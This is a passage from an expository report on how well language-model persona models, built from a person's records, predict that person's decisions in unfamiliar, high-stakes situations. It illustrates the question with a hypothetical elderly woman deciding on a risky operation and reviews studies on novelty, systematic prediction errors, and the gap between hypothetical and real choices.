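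This result concerns real decisions, but the score is for the committee as a whole, not for any one member. GPT-4o mini's training data also run into 2023, so they may include the outcomes of some of the meetings. When Helm and Dassori used the personas to rank members by their preference for higher rates, the ranking matched the members' reputations fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Averaging numerical representations of each member's past statements did equally well, so the personas added nothing to the ranking. Helm and Dassori also cite earlier work in which Helm and colleagues built a persona of each member of Congress to predict votes on legislation.

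A persona model of a judge would have to beat older statistical methods. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, predicted 71.9% of US Supreme Court justices' votes over nearly two centuries from features of the cases and the court, without modelling anyone's prose. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023) describes a separate model for each justice, built from the questions that the justice asked in court. These models predicted 73% of votes, compared with about 60% for assuming that the side bringing the appeal always wins. But the justices asked those questions while already reacting to the case being decided, and Ruth's family has no record of her reacting to the surgeon's proposal.

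A newer test, in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), uses only earlier writing. It condenses a judge's past opinions into a profile of leanings on fourteen questions, then has a language model predict the judge's ruling in another case from that profile. The setup prevents the model from relying on what it had already learned about the judge. Judicial opinions suit this test unusually well because judges explain why they rejected the losing side's argument, a kind of reasoning that Ruth's letters mostly leave out.

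## How much accuracy is lost when the situation is new?

A judge's next case usually resembles earlier ones, but Ruth's operation resembles almost nothing in her archive. It is out of distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the data behind the model. A few recent studies have measured how much accuracy falls as situations become less like the data a model has about a person, and the losses can be large. In the most direct test, an interview about one political topic hardly helped GPT-4o predict the same person's views on another.

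### Five degrees of novelty

A situation can be new in several ways, and a model may cope with some of them better than others.

| What is new | What Ruth's archive contains | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| The question | An angry email about a care home | Whether she would accept a live-in carer |
| The topic | Letters about teaching and family | Whether she would leave her body to medical research |
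| The kind of task | Opinions about doctors | Which of two treatments she would choose, given the odds for each |
| The facts | A vow never to leave her house | Whether she would move now that she can't climb the stairs |
| The stakes | Her consent to a cataract operation | Whether she would consent to an operation with a one in ten chance of killing her |

The order is only a rough guide to difficulty. A question on a new topic may be easy if nearly everyone answers it the same way, and a small change in the facts may matter a lot to Ruth. A decision can also be new in several ways at once. Her operation changes the question, the kind of task and the stakes, and if her daughter has just offered her a room, the facts have changed too.

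### New situations and new rules of choice

Let *x* be the situation, including the odds and who is in the room, and let *y* be Ruth's choice. *P(x)* describes how often each kind of situation occurs. *P(y|x)* is the probability that Ruth chooses *y* in situation *x*, so it is in effect her rule for choosing.

Suppose Ruth has agreed to four operations, each with less than a 1% chance of killing her, and would refuse any with a risk above 5%. An operation with a 10% risk is unlike anything in her record, so it changes *P(x)*, the distribution of choices she faces, but not *P(y|x)*, how she would decide given a particular choice. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift. Her record fits the rule "always accept" as well as it fits "accept below 5%". Asking her about a dangerous operation would help a model tell the two rules apart, whereas a fifth safe operation would fit both.

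Suppose Ruth's husband dies in hospital, and afterwards she would refuse even the operations she used to accept. The same situation now leads to a different choice, so *P(y|x)* has changed, which researchers call concept shift. Every letter from before his death is evidence for a rule she has given up, and adding more of them would make a model more confident in the wrong answer.

The boundary between the two depends on what counts as part of the situation. If *x* includes her husband's death, Ruth may have had a single rule all along, and the model has no record of her as a widow. This matters in practice because her family can tell the model about the death, but not about a change of heart she never mentioned.

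The experiments below mostly give models new situations. They cover too short a period to show much about changes in people's rules.

### When the facts change

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both new questions and changed facts. The study recruited more than 120 people and kept 54 after quality checks. The topics were universal healthcare, surveillance cameras, and zoning rules that would allow taller apartment buildings.

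Participants rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10, and rated from 1 to 5 how much each of ten or more reasons influenced them. They then rated their support and some of the reasons again under hypothetical changes, such as rents falling by 10 to 15% after the zoning change, universal healthcare saving each household $3,000 a year, or the authorities keeping camera footage for only 48 hours. A chatbot also interviewed them about their thinking, asking follow-up questions based on their answers.

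The researchers turned this material into 1,742 test items. In 356 of them, a model had to infer a current belief, such as whether more reliable technology would raise or lower the person's support for cameras. These are unseen questions on a familiar topic. The other 1,386 were updates, in which the model had to predict a rating after the facts changed.

| | Current beliefs | Updates |
|---|---|---|
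| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Best system | 77.6% (Qwen2.5-32B with retrieval) | 68.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Participants' own retest | 84.8% | 85.7% |

The best system covered about 62% of the distance between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the participants' own consistency on current beliefs, but only 38% on updates. These percentages are approximate, partly because the reported average error of the most-common-answer baseline on updates is too large to fit its 58.2% accuracy. One of those two figures may be wrong or use a different scale.

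The scoring of updates was also generous, counting a prediction as correct if it was within one point on the five-point scale or two points on the ten-point scale. A prediction of 5 out of 10 would therefore be correct both for someone who opposed the policy with a 3 and for someone who supported it with a 7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the exact rating only 27% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on that measure, did so 36% of the time.

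The retest figures come from only 13 people. Eighteen participants answered again after 14 days, and the researchers kept those whose demographic answers were consistent. That check may have favoured careful respondents and so raised the ceiling a little. Even so, the gap on updates is too wide to be chance. The 95% confidence interval is 80.9% to 90.4% for the retest and 64.4% to 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On current beliefs, the intervals for the best systems and the retest overlap, so those systems may be closer to the ceiling than they look.

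GPT-4o had particular trouble predicting whether an opinion would change. On healthcare, it was right only 49% of the time. When it predicted a change and the person's rating did change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. A model of Ruth might similarly predict correctly that her daughter's offer of a room would make the operation more acceptable to her, but fail to predict whether the offer would change her answer.

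### The same person on another topic

Li and colleagues changed the interview in the prompt to find out what the models were using. The table shows the results for the two models they tested most fully.

| Information given to the model | GPT-4o, beliefs | GPT-4o, updates | Qwen2.5-32B, beliefs | Qwen2.5-32B, updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% | 50.9% | 32.1% |
| Another person's interview, right topic | 54.5% | 39.3% | 60.4% | 38.2% |
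| Right person's interview, another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% | 55.8% | 33.1% |
| Right person's interview, right topic | 74.7% | 63.1% | 77.2% | 59.0% |

When GPT-4o had an interview with the same person on a different topic, its accuracy fell from 74.66% to 58.56% on beliefs and from 63.11% to 44.64% on updates. Compared with demographics alone, the off-topic interview made almost no difference on beliefs and raised accuracy on updates by about five points.

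All four scores on a new topic were also lower than the scores from guessing the most common answer, which were 65.8% and 58.2%. Guessing this way requires knowing how people usually answer these questions, but it doesn't use the interview.

Most of the gain came from what the particular person had said in the interview. An interview about zoning also contains facts and arguments about zoning, which might help a model predict anyone's answers. The cross-person control tested this by giving the model a stranger's interview on the same topic. GPT-4o did no better with it than with demographics alone. Qwen2.5-32B improved by six to ten points, compared with about 26 with the right person's interview.

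The two controls suggest that the models relied on what a person had said about the topic and learned little from the interview about how that person thinks in general. But the stranger's interview is a fairly easy control, like any random identity swap. An interview with someone who had given the same initial rating would have better tested whether the model learns anything about a person beyond their support or opposition.

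Averages hide large differences between people. For one of the four participants whose GPT-4o results are reported separately, accuracy on updates was 92% with an interview on the right topic, 84% with one on another topic, and 39% with demographics alone. For another, accuracy was 30% with demographics alone and did not improve with an interview on a different topic. Some people may have convictions that they apply everywhere, but Ruth's family would have no obvious way to tell whether she is one of them.

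Strong convictions can have exceptions. One participant opposed redistribution in healthcare and housing and wanted the government to stay out of both, but welcomed police cameras because safety mattered more to them. A model that had inferred a general distrust of government from the zoning interview would have wrongly predicted opposition to the cameras.

### More interview, little more accuracy

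If models have too little information about a person, longer interviews should help. Going from five exchanges to the full interview raised accuracy on current beliefs by 5.2 points, though with a wide margin of error. But accuracy on updates changed by no more than a point at any length. For Qwen2.5-32B, it fell from 61.8% to 59.0%.

A further experiment on the camera questions suggests why. When the researchers kept the first seven exchanges of each interview and replaced the rest with small talk about the weather, accuracy on updates stayed the same or improved slightly. When they removed the first seven exchanges and kept the rest, accuracy dropped sharply. In a sample transcript, the first question asks how far the participant supports the policy, so the early exchanges may matter mainly because participants state their position in them.

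These interviews were short and covered only one topic, so they can't show what forty years of letters would add. But they suggest that a few statements on the relevant subject can be more useful than a large amount of other material.

### From one kind of task to another

HugAgent changed the topic and the facts, but participants always gave opinions. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, tested whether people's behaviour in one kind of task helps to predict their behaviour in another. In the study, published in October 2026, 601 people completed short online tasks in two of four categories:

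- learning which options pay best
- weighing risks and delays
- sorting objects and estimating quantities
- sharing money or cooperating with others

Each category had three tasks. The researchers then trained a model, Cross-Centaur, to predict a person's choices in one task from their record in another. They compared it with Centaur, a model trained on many psychology experiments without linking each person's results across tasks. Both started from Qwen3-8B.

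The score is the negative log likelihood, which depends on the probability that the model gave to each choice the person actually made:

*score = average of −ln(probability given to the actual choice)*

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the actual choice a 50% probability would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would score 0.51.

For people it had not trained on, Cross-Centaur beat Centaur in every category, even when its evidence about a person came from a task in a different category. On tasks involving risk and delay, for example, it scored 0.720 with such evidence, compared with 0.802 for Centaur (lower is better). It may have learned how a person's habits carry over from one kind of task to another, or only how people in general behave in these twelve tasks.

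Asano and colleagues distinguished between the two explanations with an identity swap, in which they replaced each person's record with someone else's from the same task. The table shows how much better Cross-Centaur scored with the person's own record than with someone else's.

| Choices to predict | Record from the same task | Record from a similar task | Record from another category |
|---|---|---|---|
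| Learning what pays | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Risk and delay | 0.130 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| Sorting and estimating | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Sharing and cooperating | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.005 |

The gain for the individual is clear within a task and smaller between similar tasks. A difference of 0.075 means the right record raised the probability the model gave to the person's actual choices by roughly 8%. With a record from another category, the largest gain was about half a percent. Cross-Centaur's advantage over Centaur on distant tasks therefore comes almost entirely from better prediction of how people usually behave.

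The paper's main text averages over these distances and concludes that the model uses evidence about individuals across tasks. That conclusion holds for similar tasks, but the appendix breakdown gives very little support for it when the tasks belong to different categories.

The near-zero figures may understate how much the model can learn about a person from a record of other kinds of choices, for two reasons. First, when the model predicted someone's tenth choice in a task, it could already see the first nine, so a record from elsewhere had less to add. Ruth's family would have no earlier choices of the same kind, so a test that scored only the first choice would be closer to their problem. Second, the model may hold some individual information that barely affects its predictions. The researchers tried to read from the model's internal activity whether a person was above or below the median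 on a trait such as willingness to take risks. With a record from another category, they were right between 48% and 63% of the time, depending on the kind of task, where guessing gives 50%.

In a harder test, the researchers had the model predict choices in a task they had left out of its training. Cross-Centaur beat Centaur on nine of the twelve tasks tested, by between 0.002 and 0.053, and did worse on the other three. The researchers report no identity swap for these tasks, so the small gains may come from predicting the average person better, not each individual.

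### A larger model and withheld questionnaires

Chiron, a model from November 2026, learned from far more people. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) built it by training Qwen3.6-35B on over a million answers and choices in 25 domains, mostly personality and attitude questionnaires, with some personal writing. They also kept four domains out of this training. For each person in the test, the model received part of their record and predicted answers in the rest.

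| | Chiron | Best of four other models | Chiron's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar domains | 52.2% | 42.5% | 9.7 points |
| Withheld domains | 39.1% | 37.0% | 2.1 points |

The other models included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Chiron's accuracy fell by 13.1 points between the two rows, but only part of that drop is due to the domains being new. The best score among the other models also fell, by 5.5 points, although they had no special training in either set of domains, so the withheld questions were probably harder to predict. Chiron's lead shrank by 7.6 points, which is better evidence than its total drop that much of what it learned did not carry over to new questionnaires.

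The withheld domains were also less new than they sound. All four consist of questionnaires, covering personality, manipulativeness and vocational interests. Three also appear in the data for a separate part of Chiron's training, where it learned to score personality traits. The model also received some of the person's own answers to the questionnaire it was being tested on. For Ruth, this would be like having her answers to half of a questionnaire about surgery and predicting the rest. Even if the questionnaire were new to the model, her family would already have evidence of her views on surgery.

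Ye and colleagues report no average-answer baseline or identity swap in their main results, so those results don't show whether Chiron got better at predicting the individual or the average person.

One experiment shows that Chiron's predictions respond to personal details. The researchers replaced three disorganised habits in a short set of personal notes with orderly ones, such as planning tasks in advance. Chiron's predicted interest in maintaining employee records rose from 2.3 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. But the experiment can't show whether a change of that size is accurate, because no real person had lived with each set of habits and answered the question.

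### Which kinds of novelty researchers have tested

The evidence covers some of the five degrees much better than others. The table includes the survey and games by Park and colleagues and the 19 new studies by Peng and colleagues.

| What is new | Where researchers tested it | Did information about the person help? |
|---|---|---|
| The question | HugAgent, Chiron, Park's survey | Yes in HugAgent and Park's survey, unclear for Chiron |
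| The topic | HugAgent, some of Peng's 19 studies | Little |
| The kind of task | Cross-Centaur, Park's economic games, some of Peng's 19 studies | A little, mainly between similar tasks |
| The facts | HugAgent | Yes, when the interview covered the same topic |
| The stakes | None of these studies | Unknown |

The result for changed facts is the most encouraging one for Ruth's family, but it comes from 54 people who only imagined changes to public policy and faced no consequences from their answers. The family would also need a record of Ruth discussing something close to the operation, because interviews on other topics helped so little.

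None of the studies varied the stakes while keeping the rest of the situation the same. In Cross-Centaur, participants could earn a bonus of at most £3 for good choices, and the games in Park's study also involved small sums. We therefore can't tell from these models' scores whether people's choices change when the consequences become serious.

The studies also didn't test how well models predict people whose way of choosing has changed. HugAgent retested participants after two weeks, and participants in Cross-Centaur typically finished all their tasks in 36 minutes. Neither study followed people through a bereavement or a serious diagnosis, when old evidence is most likely to mislead. No study measured accuracy when the topic, task, facts and stakes all changed together, as they might for Ruth.

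## In what ways do predictions go wrong outside familiar ground?

When Ruth's archive contains nothing about a question, her persona model still answers it. The answer comes mostly from the base model's training, adjusted a little by whatever the model has learned about her. Persona models of different people therefore tend to make similar mistakes, and a tester can partly predict the direction of those mistakes.

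### Falling back on the default

Peng and colleagues describe the problem in terms borrowed from Bayesian statistics. The base model has a default answer to each question, and the personal record moves that answer some of the way towards the person. In a simple version, *w* is the fraction of the distance that the record covers:

*prediction = default + w × (person − default)*

*error = prediction − person = (1 − w) × (default − person)*

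Suppose we ask how willing Ruth would be to have a risky operation, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the default is 80, Ruth's own answer is 40 and *w* is 0.25, the prediction is 70, which is 30 points too high.

The default often differs from the human average. In the 19-study comparison, the persona models' average answer typically differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error expected from surveying only ten people. Because of this gap, predictions that are too high for some people don't fully cancel those that are too low for others. For Ruth alone, the errors may not cancel at all. If the default is above her on ten related questions, all ten predictions will be too high.

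Giving a model someone's own writing doesn't necessarily improve its predictions about them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their texts. Many predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's default. This often kept the average error low because most people are near the average, but a low average error is little evidence that a model can predict someone unusual. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, and only for some traits.

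### Five distortions in the 19 studies

Peng and colleagues also searched their GPT-4.1 results for patterns in the errors and found five. They had not planned this search, though researchers had reported similar patterns in earlier work on simulated respondents.

The persona models' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. When asked about their father's education, for example, nearly all gave high school as the highest level he had completed. On average, a persona model's answers differed from those of GPT-4.1 with no persona by 0.175 of the scale, and from its human's by 0.252. Some of the difference from the human is unavoidable, because people who repeated the Twin-2K-500 tasks differed from their own earlier answers by about 0.18 of the scale.

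A tester can detect this by comparing the spread of predictions with the spread of human answers. But predictions for individuals don't necessarily need to vary as much as the answers do. If predictions correlate with answers at 0.2, the squared error is smallest when their spread is a fifth of the human spread, because a forecaster who knows little should stay near the average. GPT-4.1's predictions had 63% of the human spread. For Ruth's family, whether the default is the right average matters more than the size of the spread.

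When the persona models moved away from the default, they moved largely towards a demographic stereotype. Their answers differed by only 0.132 of the scale from those of models given only demographics. One of the 19 studies asked about government regulation of hidden charges, such as hotels' resort fees. For each step towards "very conservative" on a five-point ideology scale, support for regulation fell by 0.44 points out of seven among people and by 0.97 points among the persona models. A tester can check for this exaggeration by fitting a line to each set of answers and comparing the slopes.

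Predictions also tended to be more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The base model may have learned from more text by and about such people, but part of the gap could arise because predictions near the middle of a scale favor moderates. If a model predicts 4 on a 7-point scale for everyone's answer to a question about taxes, it will be exactly right for a moderate who answers 4 and three points off for someone who answers 1 or 7, even if it has no information about any of them. A tester should therefore compare accuracy between groups and check how much of the gap also appears when everyone's prediction is the average answer to each question.

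The persona models' opinions differed from their humans' in consistent directions. Their answers showed more trust in other people and more comfort with technology, including hiring by algorithm and targeted advertising. For someone of average ideology, the models' support for regulating fees was 0.44 points higher than people's. To find a bias like this, a tester has to record whether each error is too high or too low, then check whether errors on unrelated subjects go in the same direction. If the bias towards technology extended to surgery, Ruth's model would accept too readily, but none of the 19 studies tested that.

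The persona models were too knowledgeable and too rational. People picked the correct definition of a fee 52% of the time, while their persona models did so 99.9% of the time, despite instructions to allow for human limitations and biases. The models also failed to show the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a clearly worse version of it is added. Testers can detect this distortion by giving people and models unfamiliar problems that have correct answers and comparing how often each gets them wrong.

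Ruth might hear "one in ten" and feel sure she will be the one. If so, a model that weighs the odds correctly will mispredict her. This may have happened in Twin-2K-500, where many participants refused a vaccine that was half as deadly as the flu, but few of their persona models did.

### What post-training changes

Some of these distortions may come from post-training. A language model first learns only to continue text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by teaching it to follow instructions, reason correctly and give answers that people like.

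In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after post-training. They measured how much probability each model gave to people's actual responses in Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses by 208,000 people in hundreds of experiments. The versions without post-training did better in almost every comparison.

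The average loss was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it has grown. In the Qwen family, the loss from instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the versions without that training kept improving. The researchers found that the models' most likely answers also became less accurate. A drop in randomness alone would not cause that, so it can't fully explain the loss.

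Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, explain mathematically how training on people's preferences can cause this. It multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on how much people like it:

*new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)*

The reward measures how much people like the answer, and β controls how closely the model must stick to its old probabilities. Suppose 55% of patients would accept an operation, and a model starts with that probability. If people like reading a hopeful acceptance enough to triple its weight, the probability rises to (0.55 × 3) ÷ (0.55 × 3 + 0.45), or 79%, even if no one is mistaken about patients.

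Yuan and colleagues trained two small models on answers that people had written online, giving more weight to the ones readers preferred. The stronger the weighting, the less probability the models gave to other answers that people had really written. Favouring unpopular answers or shuffling the weights at random had the same effect. Any uneven weighting therefore makes a model of human answers less accurate, and people's preferences determine which kinds of answer it favours. The experiment used written answers to questions, so it can't show how much the same training shifts predictions of medical choices.

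### Recalling an experiment instead of predicting a person

A model that is too rational on new problems can still reproduce a famous human bias. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep the option they already have, with two questions. One used the wording of a well-known organ donation experiment. The other was about green energy and gave the suppliers new names.

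On organ donation, the persona models showed a strong default effect, the textbook result, while their humans showed no clear effect. When registration was the default, 88% of the models stayed registered, compared with 61% of the people. On green energy, the people showed a strong default effect and the models didn't.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, varied whether the prompt named the experiment. The task came from Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. About a third of real participants go along with the group. gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt left the experiment unnamed, but conformed 83% of the time when the prompt named it. It may have treated the name as an instruction to conform. Naming the experiment hardly changed the behavior of two Llama models.

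Recall of published studies can't explain every failure. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) found that a model's ability to identify a study was neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing its results, and that models replicated the best-known experiments worst. Still, success on a published experiment is weak evidence about new situations, which researchers have rarely tested. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies in which only one, by Hewitt and colleagues, compared models' predictions for new scenarios with people's. For Ruth, a tester would need to write new cases, because a dilemma from a medical ethics textbook may have a familiar answer.

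### Wording and long conversations

A model's choice can depend on details that shouldn't matter. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, asked Qwen3.5 models to play a patient, a doctor or an operations manager and choose between ways of running an emergency department. The options differed in waiting times and in the opening hours of a minor injuries unit, but the choices depended largely on which option was listed first. Waiting times and opening hours clearly helped to predict the choices in only two of the six combinations of model and role once the order was taken into account.

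A single sentence about personality can matter just as much. When Bose described Llama 3.3 70B as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, its conformity rose from 0.4% to 46% in an Asch experiment identified by name. Conformity fell to 4% when made-up symbols replaced the lines.

Persona models can also respond too little to changes that affect people. In one of the 19 studies, Peng and colleagues asked participants to consider the opposing view or to imagine themselves in different situations. These instructions changed people's answers more than their persona models' answers. Ruth's family should reverse the options and reword the question to check that the answer stays the same. They should therefore also change something that would matter to her, such as whether she could still live at home, and check that the answer changes.

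The persona can also fade during a long conversation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD telling a friend about their day. The same four models rated the symptoms in each stretch of conversation from 0 to 54. Over 28 turns, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

Repeating the full persona description slowed the later decline by 35 to 38%, and a short reminder slowed it by 22 to 27%. Having a second model compare recent behaviour with the start of the conversation and write specific corrections worked best, slowing the decline by 87%. None of the remedies stopped the decline. The study had no real students for comparison, so part of the decline may be normal, as people run out of new things to say about their symptoms.

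Leins and colleagues also cite evidence that a persona can fade in free conversation while the model still answers direct questions in character. Ruth's family could therefore miss the fading if they checked only with a questionnaire. Asking about the operation in a fresh conversation would be safer than asking at the end of a long, reassuring chat.

### Convincing reasons and agreeing copies

Ruth's model will probably explain its answer, and the explanation may sound exactly like her. "I've had a good run, and I won't spend what's left of it being a nuisance" would persuade a grieving family, but so might a reason for the opposite choice, such as "I never walked out before the last act, and I'm not starting now." If the model can write an equally convincing reason for either choice, a convincing reason isn't evidence that the prediction is right.

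The model's explanation also may not describe what produced the answer. In Bose's conformity experiment, the model's output sometimes included the correct line length but ended with the group's wrong answer, citing the consensus. Bose cautions that such text doesn't reveal the mechanism. If the order of the options had determined the answer about Ruth's operation, an explanation written in her voice would not show this.

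The family can ask the model to argue for the opposite choice and see whether that argument sounds just as much like Ruth. They can also check any letter the model cites. A real letter in which Ruth refused a similar operation is evidence regardless of how the model interprets it.

Running the model ten times is not like asking ten friends. If the errors of any two copies correlate at *r*, and a single copy's error has a variance of 1, then for the average of *n* copies:

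*variance of the error = r + (1 − r) ÷ n*

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.9 between repeated answers from the same model on rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, averaging answers from ten copies leaves 0.9 + 0.1 ÷ 10, or 0.91, of the variance of a single answer. The typical error is therefore only about 5% smaller, and agreement among the copies mostly shows that the model repeats its answers.

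Using models from different companies helps, but less than one might hope, because their errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one large set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

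Letting the copies discuss the question can make matters worse. Boresta and colleagues found that discussion between models playing different roles could erase the differences between those roles, while averaging their scores preserved them.

### A coin toss Ruth would refuse

Suppose someone offers Ruth a coin toss in which she wins $150 on heads and loses $100 on tails. On average she would gain $25, but she hates losing money. Economists describe this with a loss-aversion parameter, λ, which measures how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain:

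*value of the bet = 0.5 × gain − 0.5 × λ × loss*

If Ruth's λ is 2, the bet is worth 75 − 100 = −25 to her, so she refuses. She would accept only if the prize were more than twice the possible loss.

Her letters show that she is careful with money, but they never mention a bet, so the model has no figure for her λ and starts from its default. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that Qwen3 reasoning models had a λ of about 1 for even-odds gambles like this one, meaning that losses and gains weighed the same. At that value the bet is worth 75 − 50 = +25, and the model accepts.

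Suppose the letters move the persona model's λ in the right direction, up to 1.3. This bet only becomes unattractive above 1.5, so the model still says yes. It explains, in Ruth's voice, that she can afford to lose $100 and the odds are good. Nine more runs give the same answer. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) found similar values in a real experiment, where ChatGPT's average λ was still only about 1.2 to 1.3 after it was told that earlier participants had been loss averse.

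Her family might try to correct this by adding "Ruth is extremely cautious" to the prompt. The table uses invented values of λ to show what could happen.

| | λ | Win $150 or lose $100 | Win $400 or lose $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2.0 | Refuse | Accept |
| Base model with no persona | 1.0 | Accept | Accept |
| Persona model built from her letters | 1.3 | Accept | Accept |
| Persona model with the added label | 5.0 | Refuse | Refuse |

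Labeling a persona with a risk preference can correct one prediction but make another worse. Such labels can strongly affect a model's choices. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), models played a game about a technology race, and changing the persona from the least to the most risk-loving raised their share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people who played the same game, risk preference measured beforehand had almost no relationship with unsafe moves.

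The default can also be too cautious. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B was more cautious than people in a game about foraging near predators, and its choices varied less. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that models' attitudes to risk covered only a narrow part of the human range. A tester should therefore measure the default of the model in use. One way is to keep the loss at $100, raise the prize in small steps, and note where the base model, the persona model and the person each switch from refusing the gamble to accepting it. If Ruth switches at $200 and her model at $130, a test with a single $400 prize would miss the difference.

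### What remedies have achieved

Evidence from Binz and colleagues suggests that choosing a model with little or no post-training should make predictions slightly more human-like, but it may not make them better tailored to the individual. Adding facts such as age, education, diagnosis and questionnaire scores changed the fit to individuals' responses by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction, with or without post-training. Those facts were much less detailed than an interview or an archive of letters, so richer records could still improve the fit.

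Training on human behaviour has worked better for predicting people in general. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted responses in tasks outside its training better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that training directly on human responses restored both the average style and the variety of answers, while persona prompts restored mainly the average style. But the persona models that Peng and colleagues built from Centaur for the 19 studies performed worse than those built from GPT-4.1. The reason may be Centaur's older Llama base model or the format of the questions.

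Most of the other evidence for this remedy is about groups. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a project that trained models on the answers of many subgroups and cut the gap between predicted and real answer distributions by up to 46%. Fine-tuning can improve the spread of answers but lose information about individuals, as it did with GPT-4.1 in the 19 studies.

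Adding detail about the person has mixed effects too. In the 19 studies, the full record improved the ranking of people. But DAPLab, a Columbia University lab whose contributors include Peng and Toubia, reports that richer persona descriptions can make simulated answers more progressive. Raw records have generally done as well as summaries or better, and a summary can make predictions worse. In the study by Wang and colleagues of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, Qwen3.8's group estimates were off by 20.5 points with a few standard facts about each person and by 29.2 with a written summary.

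Correcting the estimates with some real human answers helped Wang and colleagues more, cutting GPT-5.4's error with written summaries from 23.7 points to 7.4. Ruth's family could correct a general lean towards acceptance in the same way, using the decisions of other patients who had faced the same operation. But if the model had wrongly ranked Ruth among the patients most likely to accept, the correction would not change her ranking.

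## Do a person's hypothetical answers match what they do when the stakes are real?

Even if Ruth's model had none of these faults and matched every answer she would give on a questionnaire, it could still be wrong about her operation. Researchers have scored nearly all persona models against answers that had no consequences for the people who gave them. Ruth can tick "accept" knowing that no surgeon will act on it. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the consequences are real. A model trained on hypothetical answers learns this bias too, and a test based on hypothetical answers can't detect it.

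Few experiments can ethically use stakes like Ruth's, so most of the evidence comes from money and electric shocks.

### Gambling for real money

*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) tested whether people become more cautious as the stakes rise. Participants made ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. Both lotteries had a 10% chance of paying their larger prize in the first choice, and that chance rose by ten percentage points with each choice. Someone who cared only about average winnings would pick the safer lottery four times and then switch, so picking it more often indicates caution.

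Participants first played for these small prizes. They then made the same choices with prizes 20, 50 or 90 times as large, hypothetically and then for cash. The table shows how many times out of ten they picked the safer lottery, on average.

| Size of the large prizes | People | Small prizes, real | Large prizes, hypothetical | Large prizes, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
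| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People's choices changed when they played for larger prizes, but hardly changed when they only imagined them. At the highest stakes, the safer lottery paid $180 or $144 and the riskier one paid $346.50 or $9. Six of the 18 people who faced this choice for cash avoided the riskier lottery until it was certain to pay $346.50. Asking about larger prizes in a questionnaire therefore may not reveal how someone would choose if the prizes were real.

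People also differed in how they responded to real stakes. Of the 93 who faced the twentyfold prizes both hypothetically and for real, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 made the same number of safe choices, and 7 were less cautious. The average number of safe choices rose by one, but adding one to everyone's prediction would have been wrong for the 49 who didn't become more cautious.

Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) objected to the paper because the small prizes came first, so earlier choices could have affected later ones. Holt and Laury (2005) accepted the point and ran a new experiment in which each person faced only one payment condition. Both teams' data still showed that people became more cautious as real prizes grew. Other comparisons of real and hypothetical gambles have had mixed results, and some showed no difference even for large payoffs.

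Ruth's family also can't tell from these results which way to correct her model. One of the lotteries was plainly safer, but Ruth has no safe option, since the operation might kill her and refusing it would probably shorten her life by several years.

### Paying to spare someone pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each participant £20 and 20 chances to protect another person from an electric shock. Each time, spending £1 cancelled the shock, spending less weakened it, and spending nothing left it at full strength. Participants could keep what remained, multiplied by up to ten. They watched the shocks on video, not knowing that the footage was prerecorded.

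The 20 people who faced this choice kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people, who only read a description of the choice, said they would keep £1.53 on average, and 7% said they would keep anything. A model that reproduced these answers perfectly would have predicted that 93% of people would keep nothing.

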